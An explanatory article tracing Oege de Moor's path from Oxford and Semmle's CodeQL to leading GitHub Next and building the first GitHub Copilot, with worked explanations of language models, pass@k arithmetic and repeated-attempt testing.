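# Oege de Moor, GitHub Next and the origins of GitHub Copilot

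## Who is Oege de Moor, and what was GitHub Next?

Oege de Moor is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who led GitHub Next, the research group that built the first version of GitHub Copilot. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, runs a website where many programmers store and share their code. Copilot, first released to a limited number of users in June 2021, suggests the next lines of a program as a programmer types. It runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, one small piece at a time.

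At Oxford, and then at his own company Semmle, de Moor built tools that analyse programs exactly. They parse code by the grammar of its programming language and use logic to work out facts about it. A language model has no such grammar built in and works only with probabilities. De Moor's account is interesting because he knew better than most what the exact methods could do and still chose the statistical one. His public account is short, though, and most of it comes from Sequoia Capital's *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, a podcast interview of December 2024. Sequoia is an investor in XBOW, the company de Moor founded after GitHub, which uses AI to test software for security flaws.

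### From Oxford to Semmle

De Moor took a first degree at Utrecht in 1987 and a doctorate at Oxford in 1992, and became a tutor at Magdalen College the following year, according to the college's *Professor Oege de Moor*. The University of Oxford's *Oege de Moor* page lists program derivation among his past interests. In program derivation, the programmer starts from a mathematical statement of what a program must do and rewrites it in small steps, each justified by a law, until it becomes an efficient program. If every step is sound, the program is correct and needs no testing to show it.

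De Moor told Sequoia Capital that he went into computer science because he loved coding. His first program, he said, was a word processor for his father, a professor of Semitic languages. Mathematics then took over, and he said he started a research group in programming tools to get back to code. The group had 11 postdocs and research students, according to the University of Oxford's *Programming Tools* page, and its work included the first optimising compiler for AspectJ, an extension of the Java language.

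Semmle grew out of a side problem in that work. AspectJ lets programmers write patterns that pick out moments in a program's run, but nobody had defined exactly what the patterns meant. The group did so by translating them into Datalog, a small logic language for querying databases. The University of Oxford's *Improving Software Security via Variant Analysis*, a case study written for Britain's national research assessment, presents this as one of the steps that showed Datalog could be used to analyse software in general. De Moor had also spent a sabbatical at Microsoft with Charles Simonyi, the original creator of Word and Excel. There, according to Dark Reading's *Oege de Moor*, he became interested in how growing complexity hides bugs and security holes. He founded Semmle in 2006 and left Oxford for it in July 2015.

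On 18 September 2019, GitHub announced that it was buying Semmle. It did not disclose the price, but the University of Oxford cites an estimate of $410 million by PitchBook, a financial data company. Oxford also puts Semmle's staff at 81. De Moor moved to GitHub with the purchase.

### What CodeQL does

Semmle's main product was a query language and analysis engine, first named QL and now CodeQL, that treats source code as data. A security researcher can use it to find which parts of a program pass unchecked input to a dangerous operation, much as a programmer can query a customer database to find which customers live in Leeds.

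Take a web page on which a visitor looks up a customer by name. The program behind it might contain these three lines:

```
name = request.args["name"]
command = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
database.execute(command)
```

The first line reads what the visitor typed, the second pastes it into a database command, and the third runs the command. If the visitor types an ordinary name, the database returns the matching record. But if the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the command changes so that its condition is true for every customer, and the database returns the whole table. Programmers call this flaw SQL injection because the command is written in SQL.

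CodeQL starts by parsing the program and storing its parts in a database. One table might record that the value of `name` flows into `command`, and that `command` flows into the call that runs it. The researcher then writes a query that defines a source (anything that comes from a visitor) and a sink (anything the database runs), and asks for every source that reaches a sink without passing through code that makes it safe. "Reaches" has a short definition, which refers to itself:

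```
reaches(x, y)  if  step(x, y)
reaches(x, y)  if  step(x, z)  and  reaches(z, y)
```

In words, a value reaches a place if it flows there directly, or if it flows somewhere from which it reaches that place. The rule works for paths of any length. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 2* (2023) points out that this matters because most real vulnerabilities have longer paths than teaching examples do, likely running through several files. Datalog handles such rules well, but it is deliberately weaker than a full programming language. De Moor's group accepted that limit in exchange for speed.

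Semmle became known commercially for variant analysis. Programmers tend to repeat their mistakes, so when someone finds a flaw, a researcher describes the underlying mistake as a query and runs it over the rest of the code, or over other people's code. From 2017, Microsoft's security staff used Semmle to take a bug reported in one component, such as the Edge browser's JavaScript engine, and search other components for the same pattern. GitHub's *Securing software, together* (2019) reports that by the time of the sale, researchers had used Semmle to find more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in open source projects, including the Linux kernel and Apple's XNU. This is the buyer's own announcement, so its praise for the product should be discounted, but the vulnerabilities are on public record.

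CodeQL finds only what somebody has described in a query, and it does not write code. When it raises a false alarm or misses a flaw, the cause is in the query or the database, where a person can look for and correct it.

### GitHub Next

The group that built Copilot began as the Office of the CTO (chief technology officer). Idan Gazit, an early member, told its history on Syntax's *Supper Club × Matt Rothenberg and Idan Gazit on Github Next*, a podcast for web developers. Jason Warner, who ran GitHub's engineering department of about a thousand people, left that job to become CTO and work on longer-term bets. He started with roughly five people, including de Moor. Gazit said the office existed because engineering departments reward projects with a known method and finishing date, so a growing company keeps passing over the risky ones. One example of what the office existed to try was an AI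 that could write decent code, an idea that Gazit said seemed "ridiculous" at the time.

After Warner left, GitHub had no chief technology officer, so the office needed a new name. Management proposed Innovation Lab, but the team wanted GitHub Next and got it. The team was still small when Gazit spoke, with about 20 people.

GitHub Next's job was to build working prototypes, find out whether anyone wanted them, and hand the good ones to GitHub's regular engineering teams. Gazit described the stages in IT Revolution's *Reaching for AI-Native Developer Tools* (2024). The researchers first build a tool for themselves. Then they try it with GitHub's few thousand developers, some of whom will tolerate an unfinished tool. After that, they release a technical preview to a limited number of outsiders from a waiting list, and watch where the tool breaks and whether people keep using it. Only then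 can they argue to the rest of the company that the prototype should become a product. Copilot followed this process, and by the time of the Syntax interview, three engineering teams were responsible for it.

Many prototypes never got that far, and the group treated this as normal. In *Lessons Learned From Building GitHub Copilot(s)*, its researcher Eddie Aftandilian (2024) said the team had "tried a bunch of stuff that didn't succeed", and one of his slides shows the project name SpecLang between two gravestones. In an interview summarised by Komodor (2025), Gazit described dropping prototypes that fail to "escape the lab" and shelving others as ingredients for later. These descriptions all date from after Copilot's success, when the group had a reputation and a settled routine. In 2020 it was a handful of people with permission to try things, and the routine was probably looser.

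De Moor's position in that handful is hard to date. His undated Magdalen College biography calls him "a vice president of research at GitHub". It probably describes his job in about July 2020, because it credits GitHub with over 50 million developers, the figure the company was reporting then. Oxford's page on the programming tools group, also undated, lists him as "VP of GitHub Next". Two recollections place him at the centre of the work in 2020. Mario Rodriguez, who later took charge of Copilot, traced it in part to an internal paper that de Moor and colleagues circulated that August, according to conference organiser AI Engineer's summary of his 2023 talk. Speaking in 2024 as GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke remembered de Moor, "then leading GitHub Next", at the keyboard on a video call during the 2020 lockdown, according to another AI Engineer summary, though he was tentative about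 the detail. If Gazit is right that the group took its new name only after Warner left, Dohmke may have been using a later name for what was still the Office of the CTO.

So de Moor was doing this work by August 2020, and at some point he headed the group as vice president. No exact date for his appointment or departure has come to light. The best evidence for when he left is the Sequoia Capital interview, where the host asks what he had expected of XBOW "back in January, February". That means early 2024, so he had most likely left GitHub by then. A later, undated GitHub Next staff page, *Jonathan Carter*, lists Carter as head of the group.

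### Language models, GPT-3 and Codex

The models that de Moor's group tried in 2020 came from OpenAI, an AI company in partnership with Microsoft. Aftandilian explained their name on SE Radio's *Eddie Aftandilian on GitHub Copilot* (2022): GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and "generative" means that the model produces the next token in a sequence. A token is a short run of characters, such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token it knows. Software around the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A whole function comes out in this way, one token after another. The probability of the complete sequence is the product of the separate steps:

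P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

Training sets those probabilities. The model receives a stretch of real text and predicts the next token. If it gives the true token a probability p, the error is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p shrinks. Training then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the error, and repeats this across an enormous amount of text.

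It is not obvious that this should produce working programs, and an example helps. Suppose the text so far is:

```
# compute the area of a rectangle
def area(width, height):
    return width *
```

A model trained on many programs will put most of its probability on `height`, because the name appears in the line above, programmers usually use the inputs they declare, and the comment mentions a rectangle. Nobody wrote a rule about rectangles or Python. The comment helps because programmers often describe in English what the next few lines will do, so predicting code well requires some use of the description. The model also learns grammar from its training text, and puts closing braces where they occur there, whereas a parser follows a rule that someone programmed. The people on Dohmke's lockdown call were struck that the curly braces came out in the right places when they asked for JavaScript,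 and that the model then wrote Python when they asked for it.

However, nothing in the prediction step checks the result. The model can write a call to a function that does not exist if the name looks plausible, and two runs on the same request can give two different programs, one right and one wrong. CodeQL returns the same answer each time it runs the same query on the same database, but it could not turn a comment about rectangles into code.

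GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a general model trained mostly on text from the web and books. Its ability to write code was a by-product of the code mixed in with the prose. Codex, which OpenAI announced in 2021, was a descendant of GPT-3, trained further on public source code using the same method. For the research version, OpenAI used 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million GitHub repositories (a repository stores one project's code). A production version that handled more languages powered the first Copilot. OpenAI has since reused the name Codex for a different product, a coding agent. People also mix up the names when recalling 2020. Dohmke spoke of an early preview of Codex, which he recalled as a version of GPT-3.

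Copilot still used exact analysis in the software around the model. The early model could only continue a text from its end, but programmers often type in the middle of a file, with code below the cursor that matters to the line they are writing. Gazit told Syntax that the team's software parsed the file into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its grammar, and used the tree to move the relevant code above the cursor without breaking the program's meaning. The model then continued from the end of the rearranged text, and the software inserted the suggestion at the cursor.

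## How did Copilot grow from an experiment into a product?

Albert Ziegler, a machine learning engineer in GitHub Next, told GitHub's blog that someone used to ask in a meeting about every six months whether the team should try general code generation. The team always decided against it because the models of the time could not do it.

OpenAI gave GitHub early access to GPT-3, which led to the lockdown video call of June 2020, with de Moor at the keyboard. In Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*, a 2024 interview, Dohmke called the call the first "a-ha moment", though the group also found flaws. The team then tested the model more carefully, on coding exercises from senior engineers and on functions from open source projects. By August, Dohmke said, the results had convinced them they could build a product on it.

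Dohmke told Sequoia Capital that the model on that call was GPT-3, but in *Copilots Everywhere* (Dohmke and Yan, 2024), a conversation on a conference stage, he called it "a version of GPT-3 called Codex". GPT-3 is more likely, because Ziegler also remembers starting with GPT-3 and receiving models specialised for code only later, and in Dohmke's own longer account, OpenAI adapted GPT-3 to code after the call. Every's *GitHub’s CEO on Getting 15 Million Developers to Trust AI* (2025) also gives GPT-3, but it introduces an interview with Dohmke, so it isn't independent evidence.

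### The paper and the memo

Two documents from 2020 could be considered Copilot's founding text. Rodriguez (2023), in *The AI Evolution*, called the internal paper of August 2020 a catalyst for the product. He gave its title as "An Automated AI Programmer: Fact or Fiction?" and named "Oege" and "Albert", evidently de Moor and Ziegler, among several authors. He said that many readers at GitHub answered "fiction" and that a long argument followed about what the product should be. De Moor told Sequoia Capital about a December 2020 memo in which he sketched what later became Copilot and speculated that it might one day fix bugs by itself.

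These could be the same document, with one of the two men wrong about the month. De Moor is a little loose with dates, and in the same answer he moves from the December memo to what was on his list "in the summer of 2020". But Rodriguez remembers a group paper, while de Moor says "I wrote a memo". August fits the start of the project better, because the tests convinced the team that month. When GitHub announced Copilot in June 2021, its chief executive, Nat Friedman, also said the company had been building it with OpenAI "for the last year", so a founding document from December would have come about half a year after the work began.

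The paper and the memo were most likely separate texts, the first about whether an AI programmer was possible and the second a proposal for what to build. This is a guess, because no public copy of either has turned up.

### The designs that failed

The team's first idea was a chatbot that would answer a programmer's coding question with code that was ready to run. Ziegler said they built a prototype, then tried putting the model into the editor, which worked so well that they forgot about the chatbot. Rodriguez remembers another early attempt, in pull requests, where colleagues review a proposed set of changes before it is merged into a project. He said only that the product "was not good in there".

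Alex Graveley, an engineer who joined the project in 2020, described more dead ends in Chroma's *Alex Graveley on Building Minion* (2024). The early model was wrong so often that the team tried generating many answers and building an interface for the programmer to pick the right one. They also tried having programmers state what they wanted before the model wrote anything. Graveley concluded that people mostly don't plan that far ahead when they code, but react to what is in front of them.

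Ryan Salva, who ran the product side as Copilot left the research group, recalled in *The role of AI in product development* (Lenny's Podcast, 2022) that the first design inside the editor listed several complete functions in a panel at the side of the window. The suggestions were useful, but programmers had to look away from the cursor to read them. The team then settled on showing suggestions in the text itself. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's free code editor, had no way for an add-on to show a suggestion several lines long, so GitHub worked with the editor's developers on how to present it and which keys would control it. Salva estimated that the design was in place by about the spring of 2021.

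GitHub returned to the chatbot idea in early 2023, when it added a chat panel to Copilot. ChatGPT had appeared by then, and the panel used the much stronger GPT-4.

### Why the editor version worked

Rodriguez credits the first Copilot's success to ghost text, speed, model quality and prompt engineering. Ghost text is a grey suggestion at the cursor that the programmer accepts by pressing Tab or rejects by continuing to type. Dohmke said on stage that the team chose ghost text as "a way of getting around hallucinations", meaning the model's confident mistakes. People already knew from email and word processors that autocomplete often guesses wrong, and they put up with it because ignoring a bad guess takes almost no effort.

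Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. A suggestion is worth having, on average, if

p × s > c

where p is the chance that it is right, s is the time a right one saves, and c is the time spent getting and checking each one. Say a correct function saves 60 seconds. If it appears unasked at the cursor and takes 3 seconds to read, it pays off when the model is right more than 5 percent of the time. If the programmer must write a question, wait, read the answer and copy it across, and this takes 40 seconds, the model has to be right more than 67 percent of the time. The times are invented, but GitHub's launch notes reported that the model got test functions right on the first try only 43 percent of the time, so a product with a high cost per attempt would have struggled. The sum leaves out the cost of accepting a wrong suggestion that looks right, which can be much larger than 3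 seconds.

Delay adds to c, and a suggestion is useless if it arrives after the programmer has typed past it. Salva said the team ran experiments to find how long programmers would wait without feeling interrupted, and the best figure was around 200 milliseconds. Rodriguez said Codex often responded in under 100 milliseconds. Neither man defined his measurement, so the numbers can't be compared closely. Eddie Aftandilian told SE Radio that the model was far too large for a programmer's own computer, so it ran on powerful machines in Microsoft's Azure data centres, and engineers at OpenAI and Azure worked hard to make it fast.

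The prompt, the text that Copilot sends to the model, improved in steps. Early versions had an embarrassing habit of suggesting Python at the top of a new file in a project written in C#. Near the top there was little code to show which language the programmer was using, so the model fell back on a popular one. The team first added a line naming the language. About a month later, they found that the file's path worked better, because the end of the file name usually gives away the language and the rest often hints at the file's purpose. Then, after several more months, Ziegler built a component that searched the programmer's other open files for text similar to the code around the cursor and copied the best matches into the prompt. A simplified prompt might look like this:

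```
# Path: shop/connectiondatabase.py
# From shop/settings.py, open in another tab:
# DATABASE_FILE = "customers.db"

import
```

The model can predict from the first line that the file is Python and needs a database library. It can take the name `DATABASE_FILE` from the next two lines instead of making one up. Johan Rosenkilde, another GitHub Next researcher, said that programmers accepted far more suggestions once Copilot could use other files. This component probably came after the public launch, when Copilot used only the text just before the cursor, according to the launch notes. The first outside users therefore had the ghost text and the speed, but their prompts contained much less context than those of later users.

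### OpenAI's models and GitHub's code

Meanwhile, OpenAI kept sending better models. Graveley said the first was not Codex but a midsize model, trained on code that OpenAI already had, which the company thought might be good for something. Ziegler remembers a Python-only model first, then a JavaScript model and a multilingual one. The multilingual model avoided problems that the JavaScript model had, and the team had not expected a single model for many languages to do so well. The multilingual line became Codex. Rosenkilde said that users could hardly feel the gains from most new versions, but the third version of Codex was plainly better, especially outside the five or so most popular languages. It arrived while he was writing F#, a less common Microsoft language, in a weekend programming contest. He said Copilot was evidently still running on the old model for the first 24 hours, and then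 the suggestions became noticeably better.

Two GitHub executives give different accounts of how OpenAI got the code to train on. Salva, who ran GitHub's infrastructure team at the time, said the team noticed a huge wave of requests to copy repositories and wondered whether it was an attack. It turned out to be OpenAI, copying public code for training. GitHub then offered to supply the data in a more convenient form. Salva said GitHub gave OpenAI a snapshot of its public code that it had already made for the Arctic Code Vault, an archive on film meant to last thousands of years. He added that OpenAI's researchers occasionally asked for updates. Dohmke told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had no special access and reached GitHub's code as many startups do, through GitHub's public interface or outside archives.

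Salva and Dohmke are both talking about public code. Neither suggests that OpenAI received private repositories, and Aftandilian told SE Radio that the model was not trained on any. The two men disagree about whether GitHub helped. Salva's account deserves more weight because it is detailed and the surge in requests affected his own team, though he mistakenly puts the vault in Finland instead of Norway. Dohmke was speaking two years later, as chief executive, about a practice that many programmers resented. If Salva is right, OpenAI had the same code as everyone else, but GitHub also packaged it and refreshed it on request, which an ordinary startup could not count on.

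### From staff preview to general sale

In early 2021 GitHub gave the prototype to its own engineers. When Aftandilian joined that March, it already worked as an add-on for Visual Studio Code, and the team was using Copilot to write Copilot. According to Friedman, hundreds of GitHub developers were using it every day by the public launch.

Dohmke remembers the staff giving Copilot a net promoter score of 72 or 73. To calculate this score, a company asks people how likely they are to recommend a product, from 0 to 10, and subtracts the percentage who answer 0 to 6 from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. A score in the 70s is very high for an unfinished developer tool, although the staff were rating their own company's invention.

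The technical preview opened on 29 June 2021. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot, an AI Pair Programmer, Is Coming to VS Code/Visual Studio* reported 325 installations that day. GitHub limited access because the model needed scarce, expensive hardware. It warned that Copilot did not test its suggestions, so they might not run, and that it sometimes used outdated libraries. Copilot worked best in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go.

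GitHub then gave tens of thousands of people access to Copilot, and later hundreds of thousands. Salva said that some GitHub Next researchers temporarily joined a new product team because nobody else knew how Copilot worked, and that they could return only when someone had learned to do their jobs. The first were returning in about August 2022. The product team had to deal with problems that had not come up with the prototype. For instance, Copilot at first had no filter for offensive text. The team added a list of blocked words, and users complained that some of the blocks were themselves offensive or got in the way of their work. GitHub later used a Microsoft model that assessed words in context.

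In June 2022 GitHub put Copilot on general sale at $10 a month after a free trial, about two years after the video call.

During the preview, the team told Dohmke that Copilot was writing 25 percent of the Python code in files where programmers had switched it on. He did not believe it and sent them back to check, but the figure held up. At the general release, Dohmke put the figure at 40 percent. Salva clarified that this too was for Python, and that other languages ranged from the high twenties to the forties. In 2023 Rodriguez put it at 46 percent. In a slide from October 2024, Aftandilian put it at 50 percent of "users' code", without mentioning that the figure had covered only files where Copilot was on.

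The percentage is only a share of text, so it is easy to read too much into it. Rodriguez described it as "really just tab, tab", a count of the completions that people accept. If a programmer writes 100 lines and takes 40 of them from Copilot, those 40 may be routine set-up code that took only a few minutes, while one difficult line took an hour. The figure also does not show whether the accepted code was correct. It is different from the acceptance rate, which is the proportion of displayed suggestions that programmers take. Aftandilian said that the acceptance rate consistently rises in the evenings and at weekends, perhaps because people are then working on small personal projects. This suggests that the acceptance rate depends partly on the kind of work people are doing, and the share of code written by Copilot very likely does too.

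### Who created Copilot?

Podcast hosts have called at least two people the "creator of GitHub Copilot". Sequoia Capital uses the title for de Moor, and Chroma uses it for Graveley. The podcast episode *What's Beyond GitHub Copilot?* describes Graveley more exactly, as principal engineer and chief architect. De Moor himself made the narrower claim that at GitHub he "had the opportunity to found the Copilot project".

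Salva provides the best support for that claim. When asked in 2022 whom he most respected in the industry, he named de Moor, calling him the primary researcher and "the true innovator for Copilot". (The transcript garbles the name as "Uga Damore", but the episode notes link to de Moor's profile.) Salva had run the product himself and had no obvious reason to give someone else the credit. Rodriguez's story of the paper and Dohmke's of the video call also put de Moor at the beginning.

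Other people did much of the work that made Copilot usable. Ziegler co-wrote the paper, worked on the early tests and built the search through open files. Graveley was on the project from 2020, when many colleagues thought it was a waste of time. Dohmke says Graveley also chose the name, hoping it would appeal to Friedman, who flew planes as a hobby. As chief executive, Friedman announced the product and publicly answered programmers' questions about it, but these accounts contain little about his part in the design. OpenAI made the models Copilot depended on, and Salva traces the original idea of training language models on code to Microsoft and OpenAI. On Aftandilian's slide, GitHub Next describes itself as having "created the original GitHub Copilot with OpenAI". De Moor therefore has a good claim to have started and led the project at GitHub, but calling him simply its "creator" gives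 him too much credit.

The exact size of the team is also unclear. De Moor told Sequoia Capital that the most interesting thing about Copilot was how few people made it, "only 10 people, something like that" at launch, and he took this as proof of how fast a small, committed team can move. Aftandilian's slides include the lesson "A small team can build a big thing", and Dohmke said that GitHub kept the team small on purpose. Dohmke remembers about three people at first and then five. According to the transcript, he said this grew to "ten teams", but he may have meant ten people, which would match de Moor's figure.

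But Dohmke also said that counting this way is "cheating a little bit". OpenAI had a team, and Microsoft had several, working on research and on training and running the models. About ten people could build the prototypes, the prompts and the interface in a year because far more people, using a great deal of expensive hardware, supplied the model. De Moor's lesson holds for a team that builds on somebody else's model, but it is little help in estimating how many people it takes to make one.

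The team also may not have been small by choice. Graveley says it was a "tiny, tiny little team" because nobody else wanted to join. GitHub Next was just as small when it worked on the projects it later abandoned, so its size can't be what set Copilot apart from them.

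## What did testing the models teach de Moor?

De Moor told Sequoia Capital that one test convinced him AI would one day carry out whole programming tasks. He gave the model a set of exercises he had used as interview questions at Oxford. "If you just give it one attempt, it didn't do it," he said. With a hundred attempts, or even a thousand, it solved most of them. He concluded that better models would need fewer attempts and could then do things like fix a bug from a written report.

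When a model failed an exercise 99 times out of 100, de Moor paid more attention to the one success, because it meant that the model could already produce the right program.

De Moor did not say how many exercises there were, which model he used or how he checked the answers. He was also speaking about four years later, as the head of a company whose product relies on repeated attempts. But OpenAI's researchers published careful measurements of the same effect in 2021, so there is evidence for his inference besides his memory.

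### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Suppose that every attempt at a problem has the same chance p of being right, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all k fail is then (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1 percent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and success within 1,000 attempts is nearly certain. For an even chance of solving an exercise, the model needs a p of only about 0.7 percent with 100 attempts, or about 0.07 percent with 1,000.

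Repeating an attempt helps only if the attempts differ. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At higher temperatures, the software picks less likely tokens more often. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that the best temperature for one mid-sized model was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. Over 100 attempts, a low temperature produces too many near-copies of the same answer.

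This is the OpenAI paper that introduced Codex. For each problem, the researchers generated n = 200 programs, counted the number c that passed the tests, and calculated

pass@k = average over all problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the 200 are all wrong. If 2 of the 200 are right, a random 100 will miss both about 25 percent of the time, so the problem adds 0.75 to the total for pass@100.

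Putting the measured success rate, c/n, into the first formula is simpler, but the result is too low on average. Suppose the model's true chance of solving a problem is 1 percent per attempt, which makes its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts 63 percent. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the researchers' formula averages 63 percent and the shortcut averages about 55 percent. This is because the shortcut's estimate falls further when the 200 programs happen to include too few successes than it rises when they include too many.

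The problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python tasks handwritten by the researchers, with an average of 7.7 tests each. They ran the programs instead of comparing them with a reference answer, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. The largest Codex model in the paper solved 28.8 percent of the problems in one attempt and 72.3 percent (70.2 percent in the abstract) in 100 attempts. The researchers said a strong student finishing an introductory course would be expected to solve more than Codex, presumably meaning in one attempt.

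HumanEval now matters mainly as history. GitHub has since tested Copilot on much larger jobs, including 500 bug fixes from real open source projects.

### How many attempts did GitHub allow?

GitHub's own tests in 2020 produced much higher scores. Ziegler told GitHub's blog that the model at first solved about half of the self-contained problems the team had collected from colleagues, and soon more than 90 percent. Dohmke told Sequoia Capital that in August 2020 the model solved 92 percent of the exercises and 52 percent of the Python functions taken from open source projects. He said the second score was lower because the open source functions were less fully specified. An interview exercise has to state everything the candidate needs, whereas a function in a real project often depends on things its description leaves out.

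Neither man said how many attempts the model had at each exercise, but a single attempt is hard to believe. OpenAI's plain GPT models solved almost none of HumanEval in one attempt. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023), even code-davinci-002, a later and stronger Codex model, solved 47 percent in one attempt and needed 100 attempts to reach 92 percent. These comparisons are rough, because GitHub's exercises may have been easier and the plain GPT model that OpenAI plotted against Codex had only 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the full GPT-3 had 175 billion.

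The launch figures of June 2021 also suggest that the 52 percent of August 2020 came from several attempts per function. GitHub removed the bodies of Python functions and asked Copilot to fill them in. It got 43 percent right on the first try and 57 percent when allowed ten tries, according to ITPro's *GitHub Copilot is an AI tool*. If the 52 percent came from single attempts on similar functions, the model got worse during ten months in which OpenAI kept improving it. Both 2020 figures most likely came from several attempts per problem. De Moor's Oxford questions may have been among the exercises, though nobody says so.

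The launch figures also show how much programming problems differ in difficulty. If Copilot had a 43 percent chance on every function, ten tries would have solved 1 − 0.57¹⁰, or more than 99 percent of them. It solved 57. A simple mixture comes close to the real result:

| Share of functions | Chance per attempt | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
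| 20% | 15% | 3% | 16% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All functions | | 43% | 56% |

The three groups are invented, and real problems don't divide so neatly. But in any mixture that fits the figures, extra attempts do nothing for the easy functions and very little for the hardest, so nearly all of the gain comes from those in between.

HumanEval has the same spread. Codex had a 90 percent chance per attempt of solving one of the easy problems, which asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. Its chance was 17 percent for a function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5 percent for one that undoes a simple scrambling of text. At 0.5 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 5 percent over ten attempts and 39 percent over 100. By de Moor's account, most of his exercises were like the text-scrambling problem.

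### Was the inference sound?

The HumanEval results give good support to de Moor's first step, that better models need fewer attempts. The figures below come from Chen and colleagues, except the last row, which comes from *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code*.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 85 million parameters | 8.2% | 12.8% | 22.4% |
| Codex, 679 million | 16.2% | 25.7% | 41.0% |
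| Codex, 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0% | 74.9% | 92.1% |

The model with 2.5 billion parameters did about as well in one attempt as the model with 85 million did in 100. Code-davinci-002 did as well in one attempt as the largest Codex model in the 2021 paper did in ten. De Moor later saw the same pattern at XBOW. He said each improvement in the underlying models reduced the number of attempts needed to break into a system.

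The second step, from fewer attempts to whole tasks, needs more care, because a hundred attempts help little unless something can pick out the right one. OpenAI's researchers measured this with Codex-S, a version of Codex that they had trained further on correct, self-contained functions. It solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval in one attempt. When the researchers generated 100 programs and used the tests to choose one, it solved 77.5 percent. When they instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5 percent, losing about five-sixths of the gain.

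The tests don't have to be thorough, however. The researchers also tried Codex on APPS, a set of programming contest problems with three worked examples each. They generated 1,000 programs per problem and kept those that got all three examples right. On the introductory problems, a single unfiltered attempt succeeded 4 percent of the time, and at least one of the 1,000 programs was correct for 25 percent of the problems. Picking one program from those that passed the examples succeeded 23 percent of the time, so three examples were enough to get nearly all the benefit of generating 1,000 programs.

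De Moor could presumably recognise a right answer to his own interview questions, and contest problems come with examples. A programmer halfway through a line usually has neither a finished specification nor a test for it. This helps explain why Graveley's attempt to have programmers choose among many answers went badly, since they had to check the answers themselves. De Moor's argument applies better to fixing a reported bug, because a project often has tests already and the steps that reproduce the bug can serve as another. It applies better still to XBOW's work, where, de Moor said, a separate program called the validator automatically confirms that a reported flaw is real before a person looks at it. When Sequoia Capital's host asked how he dealt with hallucinations, he answered that "you just have to run it many times", which is a good answer only because the validator checks the results.

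The model must also have some chance of success. It solved only about 3 percent of the hardest APPS problems, even with 1,000 attempts at each. On the rest, its chance may be zero or one in a million, but the difference hardly matters to anyone paying for the computer time.

The chance can fall to that level quickly as tasks get longer. The OpenAI researchers made artificial problems by chaining together simple operations, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character. Each added operation cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three. A person who can write a program for two such steps can write one for ten, but Codex mostly could not. If a model gets a two-step task right 20 percent of the time and each further step halves its chance, its chance at ten steps is 0.2 / 2⁸, or about 0.08 percent. It would then need about 1,300 attempts on average to succeed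 at ten steps, and more than a billion at thirty.

So de Moor could not have got from interview exercises to whole tasks by adding attempts. He needed the models to become more reliable at each step, and even a modest gain can make a long task practical. If a better model starts from the same 20 percent but loses only a tenth of its chance at each further step, it gets the ten-step task right 8.6 percent of the time and needs about 12 attempts. De Moor was betting that this gain would come, but the results of his exercises could not show that it would.

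### Turning rare successes into common ones

One way to get the gain is to train the model on its rare successes. De Moor described XBOW's plan to do this. The company runs its system on open source software on its own servers, where it can make a hundred attempts without disturbing a customer. The flaws it finds become data for training the model to find such flaws more quickly. He expected most future improvement to come from more data and from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

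Measuring pass@k before and after training like this can help show whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it has. If the score for one attempt rises and the score for a very large number of attempts stays the same, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If both rise, it can probably solve problems it couldn't before.

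The extra training that produced Codex-S raised both scores. Across models of different sizes, it added an average of 6.5 percentage points to the score for one attempt and 15.1 points to the score for 100. This happened even though the researchers had thrown out every training problem that Codex failed 100 times in a row, because they considered such problems either unclear or too hard. But some of the newly solved problems may have been ones that the old model would have solved in 10,000 attempts. Codex-S also learned from solutions written by people, which could contain methods that the model would never have produced. A model that learns only from its own successes doesn't have that help, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

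The weaker kind of training might have been enough for de Moor's purposes. The model already solved his exercises once in a hundred or a thousand attempts, and making those successes common would give him the one-attempt programmer he had in mind. This training would not help with tasks that the model never got right.

### Was the model copying?

The model might also have solved the exercises because the answers were in its training data. Interview questions circulate widely, and programmers post their solutions online. At XBOW, de Moor suspected that the system was "simply regurgitating the answers" to well-known security exercises and had new ones written. He did not mention checking for this with his Oxford questions.

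OpenAI's researchers wrote HumanEval by hand for this reason. They knew of more than ten public collections of solutions to problems from a single contest website, and Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub. GitHub's tests on open source functions carried a greater risk, since the model could have trained on the functions it was asked to complete. Yet in August 2020 it did much worse on those functions than on the exercises, so any answers it had seen cannot have helped it much.

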